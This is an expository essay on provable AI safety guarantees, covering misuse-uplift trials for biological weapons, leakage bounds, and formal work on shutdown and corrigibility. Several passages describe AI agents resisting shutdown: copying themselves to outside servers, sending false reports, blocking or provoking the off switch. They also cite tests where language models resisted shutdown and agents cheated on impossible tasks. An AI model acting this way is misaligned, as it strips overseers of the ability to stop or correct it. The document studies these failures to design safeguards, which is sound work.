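Copyright is an intermediate case, where the unit is a single work. An earlier definition limited how much more likely a model could be to copy a work in response to a prompt than a model trained without that work. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) proved that a model can satisfy this definition and still let a user recover training text word for word through a series of prompts whose answers each reveal a few bits. He also proved that training with differential privacy gives a sounder guarantee,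 provided copyright duplicates are removed from the dataset first. Cohen accepts the criticism that removing them is unrealistic for the huge datasets used to train general models. Removing duplicates of an idea would be harder still, because two statements of the same idea can share no wording.

*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) points to another difficulty, though it concerns a different kind of privacy. In computer security, the principle of least privilege gives each program only the access it needs. The paper applies this principle to people who send a service a processed version of their data, such as features extracted from a photograph of their face. The features should let the service do one task and infer nothing else. A privilege on a computer is a clearly defined action, but the term had no set meaning in this setting,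 so the paper defines it as the ability to learn one attribute of the data.

They proved that if the right result for the task is always somewhat uncertain, the features must leak at least as much about some other attribute, beyond what the result itself gives away, as they reveal about the task. In experiments on face photographs, hiding the attribute that leaked most made another leak more, which they call a "whack-a-mole" effect. They also showed that a form of differential privacy already provides the least-privilege guarantee, so the new principle doesn't avoid the drawbacks of differential privacy.

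The theorem concerns data that people hand over, so it does not directly apply to a chatbot's answers. It also concerns protecting every attribute, whereas a developer might want to protect only a short list of dangerous topics. Stadler and colleagues found that hiding a single attribute is sometimes possible, and they suggest that protecting fewer secrets could ease the trade-off. But the developer would still have to list every related fact that gives a secret away.

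### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Some newer methods do not require assumptions about what users believe. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rejects a reply if the main model assigns it a much higher probability than a small guide model trained only on a permitted subject does. The guide is not given the user's prompt, so no prompt can manipulate it. The method puts a proven cap on the probability that the system will produce any particular text, whatever the prompt.

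Limits on the probability of each text may not add up to a useful limit on the whole set. If a recipe has ten billion possible wordings, each capped at one in a billion, the caps add up to ten, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed one. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list every forbidden text, so they certify against a sample of them.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that combines several models and favours replies that enough of them would have produced with similar probability. It needs neither a list of forbidden texts nor a set of priors. The chance of a harmful reply is at most *R* times the average for the safest models, where *R* is the number of attempts the system makes before giving up. If two of three models would each produce harmful text once in a million replies, and *R* is 4,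 the limit is four in a million whatever the third model does. The third model can also hide at most log₂(*R* + 1) ≈ 2.3 bits of a message in a reply.

These limits apply to one prompt at a time, and leaks can build up over repeated use. The system also gives no reply when the safe models disagree too much. If their replies overlap by only 20%, the theory allows it to withhold a reply up to 66% of the time at *R* = 4. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that always replies eventually. Neither version helps if every model can and will provide the recipe. Kalai and colleagues see their method as better suited to catching one model with hidden aims, which makes it more relevant to loss of control than to misuse.

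In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) bound the chance that a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt, given a classifier or a person who labels replies as harmful. They search for harmful replies and add up the probabilities that the model gives them. The true chance is certain to be at least this total. The upper limit comes from random samples and holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If 1,000 sampled replies include no harmful one, their formula gives an upper limit of about 0.5% at 99% confidence, for that prompt alone.

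Other researchers try to reduce what the model can draw on. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) define privilege as the internal computation a model can reach, and restrict it separately for each request. They can prove that a lower setting makes fewer computations available, but they need experiments to find out which knowledge disappears. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) found that when existing methods suppressed hazardous biology more strongly, they usually also lowered scores in virology, a neighbouring field. Its own method kept virology scores higher at the same level of remaining hazardous knowledge, but these test scores do not prove a limit on what the model can reveal.

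### Knowing an answer and carrying out a task

A tight limit on leakage would still not limit uplift. In the earlier example, a perfect answer about the method raised a novice's chance of completing all four steps from 0.5% to 1%. If the novice was choosing between two equally likely methods and had time to try only one, that answer leaked ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. The same answer would leak just as much to a team certain to complete the other three steps, but it would raise the team's chance of success from 50% to 100%, an uplift 100 times larger.

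People can also gain an ability without learning the method. An agent might carry out a whole cyberattack and report only that it succeeded. Its user would know no more about the method than before, so the leakage about the method would be zero, even if the user could never have managed the attack alone.

Measured leakage can also overstate the danger. Glukhov and colleagues measure it with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, and someone who learns to pick the right option may still fail in the laboratory.

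## Estimating uplift by trial when it cannot be proved

Nobody can yet prove "no uplift", so researchers estimate the uplift, *p*₁ − *p*₀, with controlled trials. A trial doesn't require a model of how a poisoner thinks, but its estimate has a margin of error and applies only to the people, tasks and AI systems in the trial.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory with no instructions beyond the goal of each task. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and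 Google DeepMind, which ran without their usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet but no chatbots.

The tasks modelled the route from a genetic sequence to a working virus, using a virus that cannot replicate by itself. To succeed on the main measure, participants had to complete three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing the virus. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the rates for each task in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

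| Outcome | With chatbots | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |

Only four people with chatbots and five without completed the core sequence. Because these numbers were small, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence, in a later analysis. They estimated that chatbots multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The chatbot group also did better at 21 of the 22 smaller steps they tracked.

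Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. In the cloning task, the chatbots often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices may not have known enough to notice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, however, cites a study of tasks done entirely on a computer, in which novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

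### What the result rules out

The measured uplift was 5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of −9 to +6 points.

Before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 27% with chatbots and 12% without, a rise of 15 percentage points. The trial is strong evidence against a rise that large. But it does not rule out the 2.25-fold increase in the success rate that the forecast implied. So few people succeeded in either group that the 95% interval for the ratio is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62.

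Hong and colleagues calculate that if chatbots had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Testing a specification that limits uplift to 1 percentage point would require a far larger trial. If the true uplift were zero and 6.6% of people succeeded without help, researchers would need more than 10,000 people in each group for a 90% chance of confirming that uplift is within the limit.

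The trial also left out parts of a real attack, such as acquiring materials and equipment, which the laboratory already had. The participants were novices, so the result cannot be applied to trained biologists. The chatbots are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

### When every attempt fails

Even if nobody in a trial succeeded, the chance of success might not be zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

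(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit on the chance of success |
|---|---|
| 77 | 3.9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

Uplift can't be larger than the chance of success with the model, so a limit on that chance also limits uplift. But to set the limit at 0.1%, researchers would need 3,000 attempts that all failed, about 39 times as many people as Hong and colleagues had in their chatbot group. If one person succeeded, the same limit would require about 4,700 attempts. Even 0.1% may be too high, because if 1,000 people a year made an attempt, it would allow an average of one successful attack a year.

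The calculation also assumes that future attackers resemble the people in the trial. Student volunteers probably differ from people who want to poison someone, and a determined attacker can look for an approach that no volunteer tried. Within its model, the folder proof avoided this problem by covering every path.

### Combining the steps of an attack

Testing each step of an attack separately needs fewer people, because more of them succeed. The difficulty comes in putting the steps back together.

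In the internet-only group, 18% of participants succeeded at cloning and 12% at virus production. Participants could try virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so anyone who succeeded at both cloning and virus production had completed the whole core sequence. If success at the two tasks were independent, 0.18 × 0.12 = 2.2% would have completed it. In fact 6.6% did, presumably because people who were good at one task tended to be good at the other. Multiplying the two rates would have understated the completion rate by a factor of three.

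*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by defining the probability of each step given that the earlier steps succeeded. It then combines the chance of success with the number of attempts and the damage, as Murray and colleagues do, and compares the results with and without AI. Another factor adjusts for how the developer releases the model. It is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for vetted users, and possibly higher for a model that anyone can download and modify.

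To get the numbers, Murray and colleagues ask experts how a model's score on a benchmark would change each factor. They also explore using language models as estimators, because few people are experts in both AI and the relevant field. Anterola and colleagues did the calculation for cyberattacks, though they describe their values as illustrative. For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too limited to support a numerical threshold.

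Trial data can at least replace some of the guesses. The earlier four-step example assumed that a novice had a 10% chance of making the substance, and that a chatbot could help only with finding a method. If the chatbot also multiplies that 10% by the ratio from the Hong trial, the chance becomes 14%, with a range from 7% to 26%. With a perfect answer about the method, the uplift for the whole attack is about 0.9 percentage points, with a range from 0.2 to 2.1. The chatbot would meet a specification with a limit of 1 point on the central estimate, but at the upper end the uplift would be more than twice the limit.

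### Grading plans instead of attacks

Nobody can ethically run a trial in which people carry out real attacks with CBRN weapons. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights instead had people write attack plans, which experts graded. The model they tested had not yet been released.

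Their framework fixes three things before the study starts:

- **Who may take part.** For chemical, biological and radiological plans, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have completed a degree in the subject. For nuclear plans, there was no minimum, and the maximum was two courses in nuclear science.
- **Which threats count.** The weapon had to be capable of causing at least 100 casualties, and the plan had to cover a set chain of steps, from obtaining resources to avoiding detection. Participants received a fictional attacker's background and budget.
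- **What counts as material uplift.** The model had to improve at least one grade by a statistically significant amount that was also at least 10% of the grading scale. It had to do so both for people who wrote a plan from scratch and for people who revised one.

The researchers used three groups to separate these last two effects. One wrote plans with only public tools such as a search engine. Another had the model from the start. The third wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second.

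In the study, 527 participants produced usable plans. Two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security graded each plan without knowing whether the model had helped, and further experts joined when the grades differed too much. The graders judged accuracy, completeness and the chance that each step would succeed.

Only the radiological plans met the test for material uplift. Yet experts rated the instructions in many model-assisted plans as equal to a specialist teacher's, from 19% of biological plans to 69% of chemical ones. Expert-quality instructions did not reliably lead to better plans than people could write with public tools. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a second round of tests.

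The rule for material uplift is demanding, so a finding of "no material uplift" is weaker than it sounds. If the model raised the experts' estimate of the probability of a successful attack from 5% to 14%, the increase would not count because it is under 10 points. A large improvement in new plans would not count either unless revised plans also improved. Gupta and colleagues also correct for the number of comparisons. This reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss, and in a safety test a missed effect may do far more harm than a false alarm.

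### Measuring with the safeguards on

The Hong trial tested chatbots without their filters, a version most users never encounter. Refusals alone can substantially change a measurement. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI's biology model for approved organisations, has the same trained parameters as GPT-6 Astra, the company's main model, but refuses fewer questions. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.3%.

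Counting refusals, however, is a poor substitute for measuring uplift. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) followed biology questions through the whole system, from the model's own refusals to an added filter, and compared how often the system intervened on risky questions and on similar harmless ones. Two combinations of model and filter passed the paper's main test, but in both, the model provider's own refusals produced the entire benefit. The added filter contributed nothing in one case and made the result slightly worse in the other.

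Mahato also wanted to measure how much hazardous information remained in the answers that got through, but none of the automated judges he tried was reliable enough. His "uplift" is a change in benchmark results, and he does not claim to have shown a reduction in biological risk.

Outside testers have measured how often filters fail. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that an OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones, while the best systems refused more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than the previous version. Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before. The drop alone can't confirm this, because it could come from fewer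 false alarms or more missed attacks.

Any measurement taken with safeguards on also assumes that they stay on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes an eleven-month gap in which Anthropic's biology filters did not cover exchanges with contractors. For those exchanges, the relevant figure was the uplift from the unfiltered model.

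### How developers decide

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before this evidence is complete. OpenAI uses numerical cut-offs for some of its tests. It treated GPT-Rosalind-6 as having "High" biological capability, one level below "Critical", partly because the model scored 85% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, above the indicative threshold of 80%. Counting refusals this way helps avoid mistaking them for ignorance, but the threshold is still based on answers to questions, and nobody has shown how a score of 80% translates into successful attacks.

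*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes newer tests that OpenAI used in November 2026. In one, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. A developer can repeat such a test for every release, which would be impractical with an eight-week trial. However, a simulation may leave out the practical difficulties that most of Hong's participants could not overcome.

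Anthropic relies more on overall judgement. Its first biological and chemical threshold, CB-1, concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons. The second, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. According to MCNAIR, which published an outside review of one of these decisions, the CB-2 assessment focuses on whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work.

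In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported that the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true, since a model might help a capable team without helping it invent a new weapon, but the distinction is hard to draw. Anthropic did not make its safeguards depend on that distinction. gentic.news notes that the company applied protections for both thresholds, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched the public version with almost all biology questions blocked, partly out of concern about state weapons programmes.

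gentic.news argues that this kind of threshold favours the verdict "not crossed", because a developer can reach it simply by lacking the evidence to show otherwise. It suggests intermediate warning levels that would require action sooner. A trial by the developer Reflection illustrates the risk. In Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company describes asking novices to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either its own model, Beam, or a competitor's model, Kimi K3. There was no laboratory work. Reflection says that because the sample was small and included an extreme result, it can conclude only that neither model offers material uplift. But a small sample with an extreme result is a reason to leave the question open.

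In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, again concluded that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, this time with some uncertainty. MCNAIR asked Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with outside groups, run larger trials with people, and commission independent risk assessments.

Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes results from an exercise in which expert teams worked with the model on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no team scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. thezvi agrees, but wants Anthropic to make clear how high the numbers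 would have to be to change its judgment.

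## Writing "remains under human control" as a specification

A specification for misuse uplift needs a model of the poisoner. One for loss of control might not, because an AI system that resists its operators does so through software. The easiest version is a rule about stopping:

> Whenever an operator signals stop, the process halts within *t* seconds.

### Proving the timed stop rule

Suppose an AI agent runs as one process on a computer with a single processor core. A hardware timer interrupts the running process every 10 milliseconds and starts the scheduler, the part of the operating system that chooses which process runs next. The operator's stop signal sets a flag in memory. The scheduler first checks this flag and, if it is set, removes the agent from the list of processes that may run. This takes at most 1 millisecond.

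Whenever the signal arrives, the next timer interrupt follows within 10 milliseconds, and the scheduler deletes the agent from the list within another millisecond. The scheduler runs only processes on the list, and nothing puts a deleted process back, so the agent never runs again. The rule therefore holds with *t* = 0.011.

This argument doesn't depend on the agent's goals or intelligence, so it works for a neural network of any size, but it assumes that the timer works and that the agent can't switch off interrupts, clear the flag or edit the list.

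The proof for a relay is even simpler. A relay is a switch that a spring holds open unless current flows through a coil. If the stop signal cuts the current, the spring opens the switch and the machine loses power, so *t* is the time the spring takes. The main assumption is that the contacts haven't welded together.

A time limit is an important part of a shutdown rule. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a definition that requires only eventual shutdown, and acknowledges that an agent could meet it after resisting shutdown for some time.

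### What the rule leaves out

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) agrees that it is easy to make a simple agent stop when someone presses a button. The difficulty starts with agents capable enough to consider ways around the button.

Suppose an agent manages a hospital's electricity supply. The day before the operator presses stop, the agent copies itself to a rented server. The original halts within 11 milliseconds, as proved, but the copy keeps running. The agent may also have delegated part of its work. The rule could cover every process the agent started on the same computer, but it could not recall an order that another company's agent is already carrying out.

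The rule also does nothing if the agent sends false reports and nobody realises they should press stop. After a few years, the staff may also have forgotten how to run the supply by hand. The button would still work, but nobody could safely press it, because that would cut the power to intensive care.

Even "halt" needs a definition. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is constructing a building when it receives the signal to halt. If it drops control of its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby, but if it has to dismantle what it built, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days.

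### Making an agent willing to stop

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it. It must also not manipulate them, should repair or report broken safety measures, and must preserve the programmers' control over any new agents it creates. They turn part of this definition into five requirements for an agent's utility function, the score it tries to maximise. The function must reward the agent for shutting down when its shutdown button is pressed, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. Any new agents it creates must also obey shutdown commands, and the agent should otherwise do its normal task.

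These requirements conflict. Suppose completing the task is worth 10 to the agent, shutting down on command is worth *c*, and the operators have a 50% chance of pressing the button. The agent can give up 1 point of task value either to block the button or to behave alarmingly and raise the chance of a press to 90%.

| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block it | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
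| *c* = 0 | 5 | 9 | 0.9 |
| *c* = 10 | 10 | 9 | 9.9 |
| *c* = 20 | 15 | 9 | 18.9 |

If the shutdown reward *c* is too low, the agent blocks the button, and if it is too high, the agent gets itself shut down. It leaves the button alone only when *c* is near 10. Utility indifference adjusts the shutdown reward as the agent's prospects change, so that the agent values being shut down and continuing equally. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent obeys the button and won't give up reward to change the chance of a press.

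But this agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button, which leads to strange behaviour. In their example, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the coin is worth 5 on average. If the agent builds an arm that presses its button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The agent therefore plans as if the coin will land heads, and values building the arm at 10. It also won't accept any inconvenience to ensure that machinery it programs responds to a shutdown command.

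Later designs fixed some of these faults. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) proves six requirements for one agent design under stated conditions, but acknowledges that an agent meeting all six may still do some "lobbying".

### What interruptions teach

An agent that learns by trial and error could also learn to avoid being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Each attempt outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to go outside.

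Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if its behaviour still approaches what would be best if nobody interrupted it again. They prove that Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, is safely interruptible, and that Sarsa, a close relative, becomes so after a small change. Q-learning bases an action's value on the best action that could follow it, so forced stops don't distort what the agent learns. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually took next, even if the operator forced it.

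These proofs assume a correct reward function and a finite environment in which the agent can always reach any state from any other. They also describe only the behavior that learning converges to after unlimited time. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search algorithms can easily be given the same property. Those algorithms include the reinforcement learning methods developers commonly use on language models.

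### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models an agent that tries to serve a human's interests but is unsure what they are. The agent can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the human allow it or switch the agent off.

Suppose the agent believes that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. An overseer who never errs would allow the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

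If the overseer errs 30% of the time, a good action goes ahead 70% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 20 = 4.2 − 2.4 = 1.8

which still beats the alternatives. But if the agent is certain that the action is worth +10, deferring to this overseer is worth 7 and acting at once is worth 10, so it no longer defers.

| | Unsure agent, perfect overseer | Unsure agent, overseer errs 30% | Certain agent, overseer errs 30% |
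|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | −2 | 10 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 6 | 1.8 | 7 |

The agent doesn't have to be certain for this to happen. With the same payoffs and overseer, it defers only if its confidence that the action is good is between about 46% and 82%. It switches itself off below that range and bypasses the human above it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, deferring is never worse than the other options, and that it is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. But they don't think an agent should always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

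But an agent can be confident and wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that agents that learn human values can fail each of the shutdown requirements it considers if their model of those values is wrong. It points out that a shutdown button exists for cases where every other assurance has failed, yet in the off-switch game the agent's willingness to be stopped depends on one of those assurances, namely that it is as uncertain as it should be.

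Designers can't simply make the agent more uncertain, either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an under-confident agent is less useful. They also note that if the agent can learn about the human's wishes in other ways, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

### A definition that includes the operator

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a property of the agent and its overseer together, which they call shutdown instructability. It has three conditions:

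- Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the agent and any agents it has created shut down with probability 1.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, stopping would be better than letting the agent continue. The agent must ensure that this stays true.
- Caution: shutting the agent down leaves the human no worse off, on average, than some neutral level.

These conditions address everything the timed rule left out. Obedience covers copies and helpers the agent created. An agent violates vigilance if it hides its plans so that the human misses a necessary shutdown, and it violates caution if it makes itself indispensable to a hospital.

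Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three conditions is beneficial, meaning its expected value to the human is at least the neutral level. The vigilant human requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and the obedient agent stops. The result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, which caution guarantees is no worse than neutral.

The definition still permits some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, provided the overall result was good enough that a vigilant human would let it continue.

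A more serious obstacle is that vigilance and caution depend on what is really good for the human. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that if designers could write that down, they could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need for shutdown instructions. They suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits and penalties for irreversible effects, but leave open whether these would be reliable enough.

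### Agents that do not compare short and long lives

The philosopher Elliott Thornley focuses on the shutdown button. In his version of the problem, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes it, an agent must shut down when someone presses the button and must not try to prevent or cause the press. It should otherwise pursue its goals competently. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence the button, even when that means giving up something they value.

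One such condition is that the agent can rank any two outcomes or value them exactly equally. Suppose it is indifferent between shutting down early with one coin and running longer with three. If the longer run offers a fourth coin, the agent prefers that run and has a reason to stop people pressing the button. Thornley proposes an agent that doesn't rank runs of different lengths against each other at all. The fourth coin then gives it no reason to seek a longer run, although it still prefers four coins to three in runs of the same length. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for leaving some outcomes unranked.

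*Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops the requirement that an agent not cause a shutdown request, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe arguably should encourage people to stop it. It also limits the other requirements to certain circumstances, which a specification would have to list.

### Ranking deference above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five separate scores and adds them together with very different weights. From highest priority to lowest, the scores reward waiting for the human's decision, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task.

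The earlier agent, certain of +10 and facing an overseer who errs 30% of the time, gained 3 points on the task by acting at once. In Nayebi's design, acting at once also lowers the deference score from +1 to −1, and the weights make that loss bigger than anything the agent could gain through the lower priorities, so the agent waits however confident it is and however poor the overseer's judgement. Nayebi proves this for a single round of the game, and also proves that the best policy leaves the switch working and sends only true messages.

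Waiting doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since the human may approve a harmful action. True messages can also mislead. Nayebi counts a message as truthful if every sentence in it is true, so an agent could select true sentences that make a bad plan sound safe. Soares and colleagues had warned against adding penalties for deception to an agent that still has a motive to deceive, because it would look for methods that the definition of deception doesn't cover.

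A real system would learn the five scores imperfectly, so Nayebi also bounds the chance of failure:

P(failure) ≤ *C* × (*planning error* + 4 × *scoring error*)

*C* depends on the gaps between the weights. If *C* is 10 and both errors are 0.002, the chance of failure is at most 10%. But the scoring error in this formula is the largest error across all possible situations, which tests on a sample of situations can't establish. Nayebi extends the result to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. He also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary hacked agent will ever break the rules.

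### Checking a trained model

Most of these theorems concern idealised agents, and a trained language model has no utility function that an inspector can read. To apply a theorem to such a model, someone would have to show that the model meets the theorem's assumptions.

| Definition | What the proof concerns | What tests on a trained model can show |
|---|---|---|
| Timed stop rule | A mechanism, such as a scheduler or relay | Nothing about the model needs testing |
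| Corrigibility (Soares and colleagues) | Reward designs for an ideal agent | Whether it resists in the cases tried |
| Safe interruptibility | Learning algorithms after unlimited training | Whether interruptions changed its behaviour |
| Off-switch game | An ideal agent serving a human | Whether it defers, but not why |
| Shutdown instructability | An agent's behaviour with a particular human | Obedience in the cases tried |
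| Thornley's theorems | Agents whose preferences meet certain conditions | How it chooses between short and long runs |
| Nayebi's design | A reward design with ranked scores | Errors in the cases tried, but not the largest possible error |

Obedience is the easiest of these to test, because a tester can send a stop request at any moment and see whether the system stops. Carey and Everitt prefer a definition based on behaviour partly for this reason. But their definition requires obedience with probability 1, which no number of successful trials can establish. Researchers have proved properties of trained networks for every input in a defined range, but nobody has done this for obedience in a general agent.

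Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) report tests in which unfinished tasks caused some leading language models to resist shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes how to turn any record of an agent's actions into a shutdown test. Such tests are needed because Bouke found that only 26 of 102 agent-safety evaluations treated safe stopping as a separate outcome. He also cites a benchmark of impossible coding tasks in which giving agents an option to abort reduced cheating from 54% to 9%. This suggests that some failures to stop come from how developers set up the task.

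### Stopping and steering

Apart from Soares and colleagues' broad definition of corrigibility, these definitions mostly concern the power to stop a system. Carey and Everitt argue that this is a sensible place to begin, because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections. At the hospital, though, stopping the agent may be what the operators most want to avoid. They may need it to redirect power from one ward to another, and they may need to know whether it has done so.

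Official definitions don't settle which abilities people must keep to remain in control. The European Union's definition lists the abilities to direct, modify and shut down a model, but it could mean that people lose control when they lose any one of these, or only when they lose all three. An agent that shuts down when told to but ignores every other instruction would be out of control on the first reading and under control on the second. A specification has to adopt one reading before a proof checker can check a proof against it.

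Barrett and colleagues borrow a model from safety engineering that supports a broader view. In this model, a controller receives information through sensors, forms an understanding of the system, and acts on the system through actuators. Control can fail at any of these points. A stop button is only an actuator, so it helps little if operators misunderstand the system.

Carey and Everitt test whether a person is in control by asking what would happen if that person changed their mind. They describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and disobeys instructions, but has worked out what the user wants and stops at the right times. The results are good until the user decides they just want the chatbot to obey. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent passes this test exactly when it is obedient and ensures that the human is vigilant, provided the change of mind doesn't make the human less vigilant.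 On this account, a person in control must be able to stop the agent and have enough information to know when to do so.

A specification can state these requirements separately, because they need different evidence. The hospital's could include the timed rule, a requirement that staff can restore power by hand within ten minutes of the agent halting, and a requirement that they have meters the agent can't alter. Engineers can prove from the scheduler's code that the timed rule holds. The hospital would have to check with regular drills that staff can restore power in time, and even accurate meters would not prove that the staff understood what the agent was doing.

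## What the impossibility theorems rule out

Nayebi proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary hacked agent will ever break its rules. The proof belongs to a family of results that began in the 1930s. Some researchers take these results to mean that nobody can prove an advanced AI system safe. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), for example, uses them to argue that certifying a system across open-ended conditions is generally infeasible. Many of these results rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

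### Rice's theorem

In plain words, the theorem is:

No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none.

"What the program computes" means the outputs it gives for its inputs. The theorem doesn't cover how a program is written, such as whether its code is under 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting.

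The proof starts from the halting problem, which asks whether a program eventually stops or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this for every program. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs it on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts, making the prediction wrong.

Now suppose a checker could decide whether any program ever opens the file keys.txt. Take any program Q and write a new program with two steps:

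1. Run Q in a simulation where it can't open real files.
2. Open keys.txt.

The new program opens keys.txt exactly when Q stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Replacing the second step with "behave like a program that has the property" proves the theorem for another property. If Q never stops, the new program never answers. When never answering counts as having the property, the second step therefore uses a program that lacks it.

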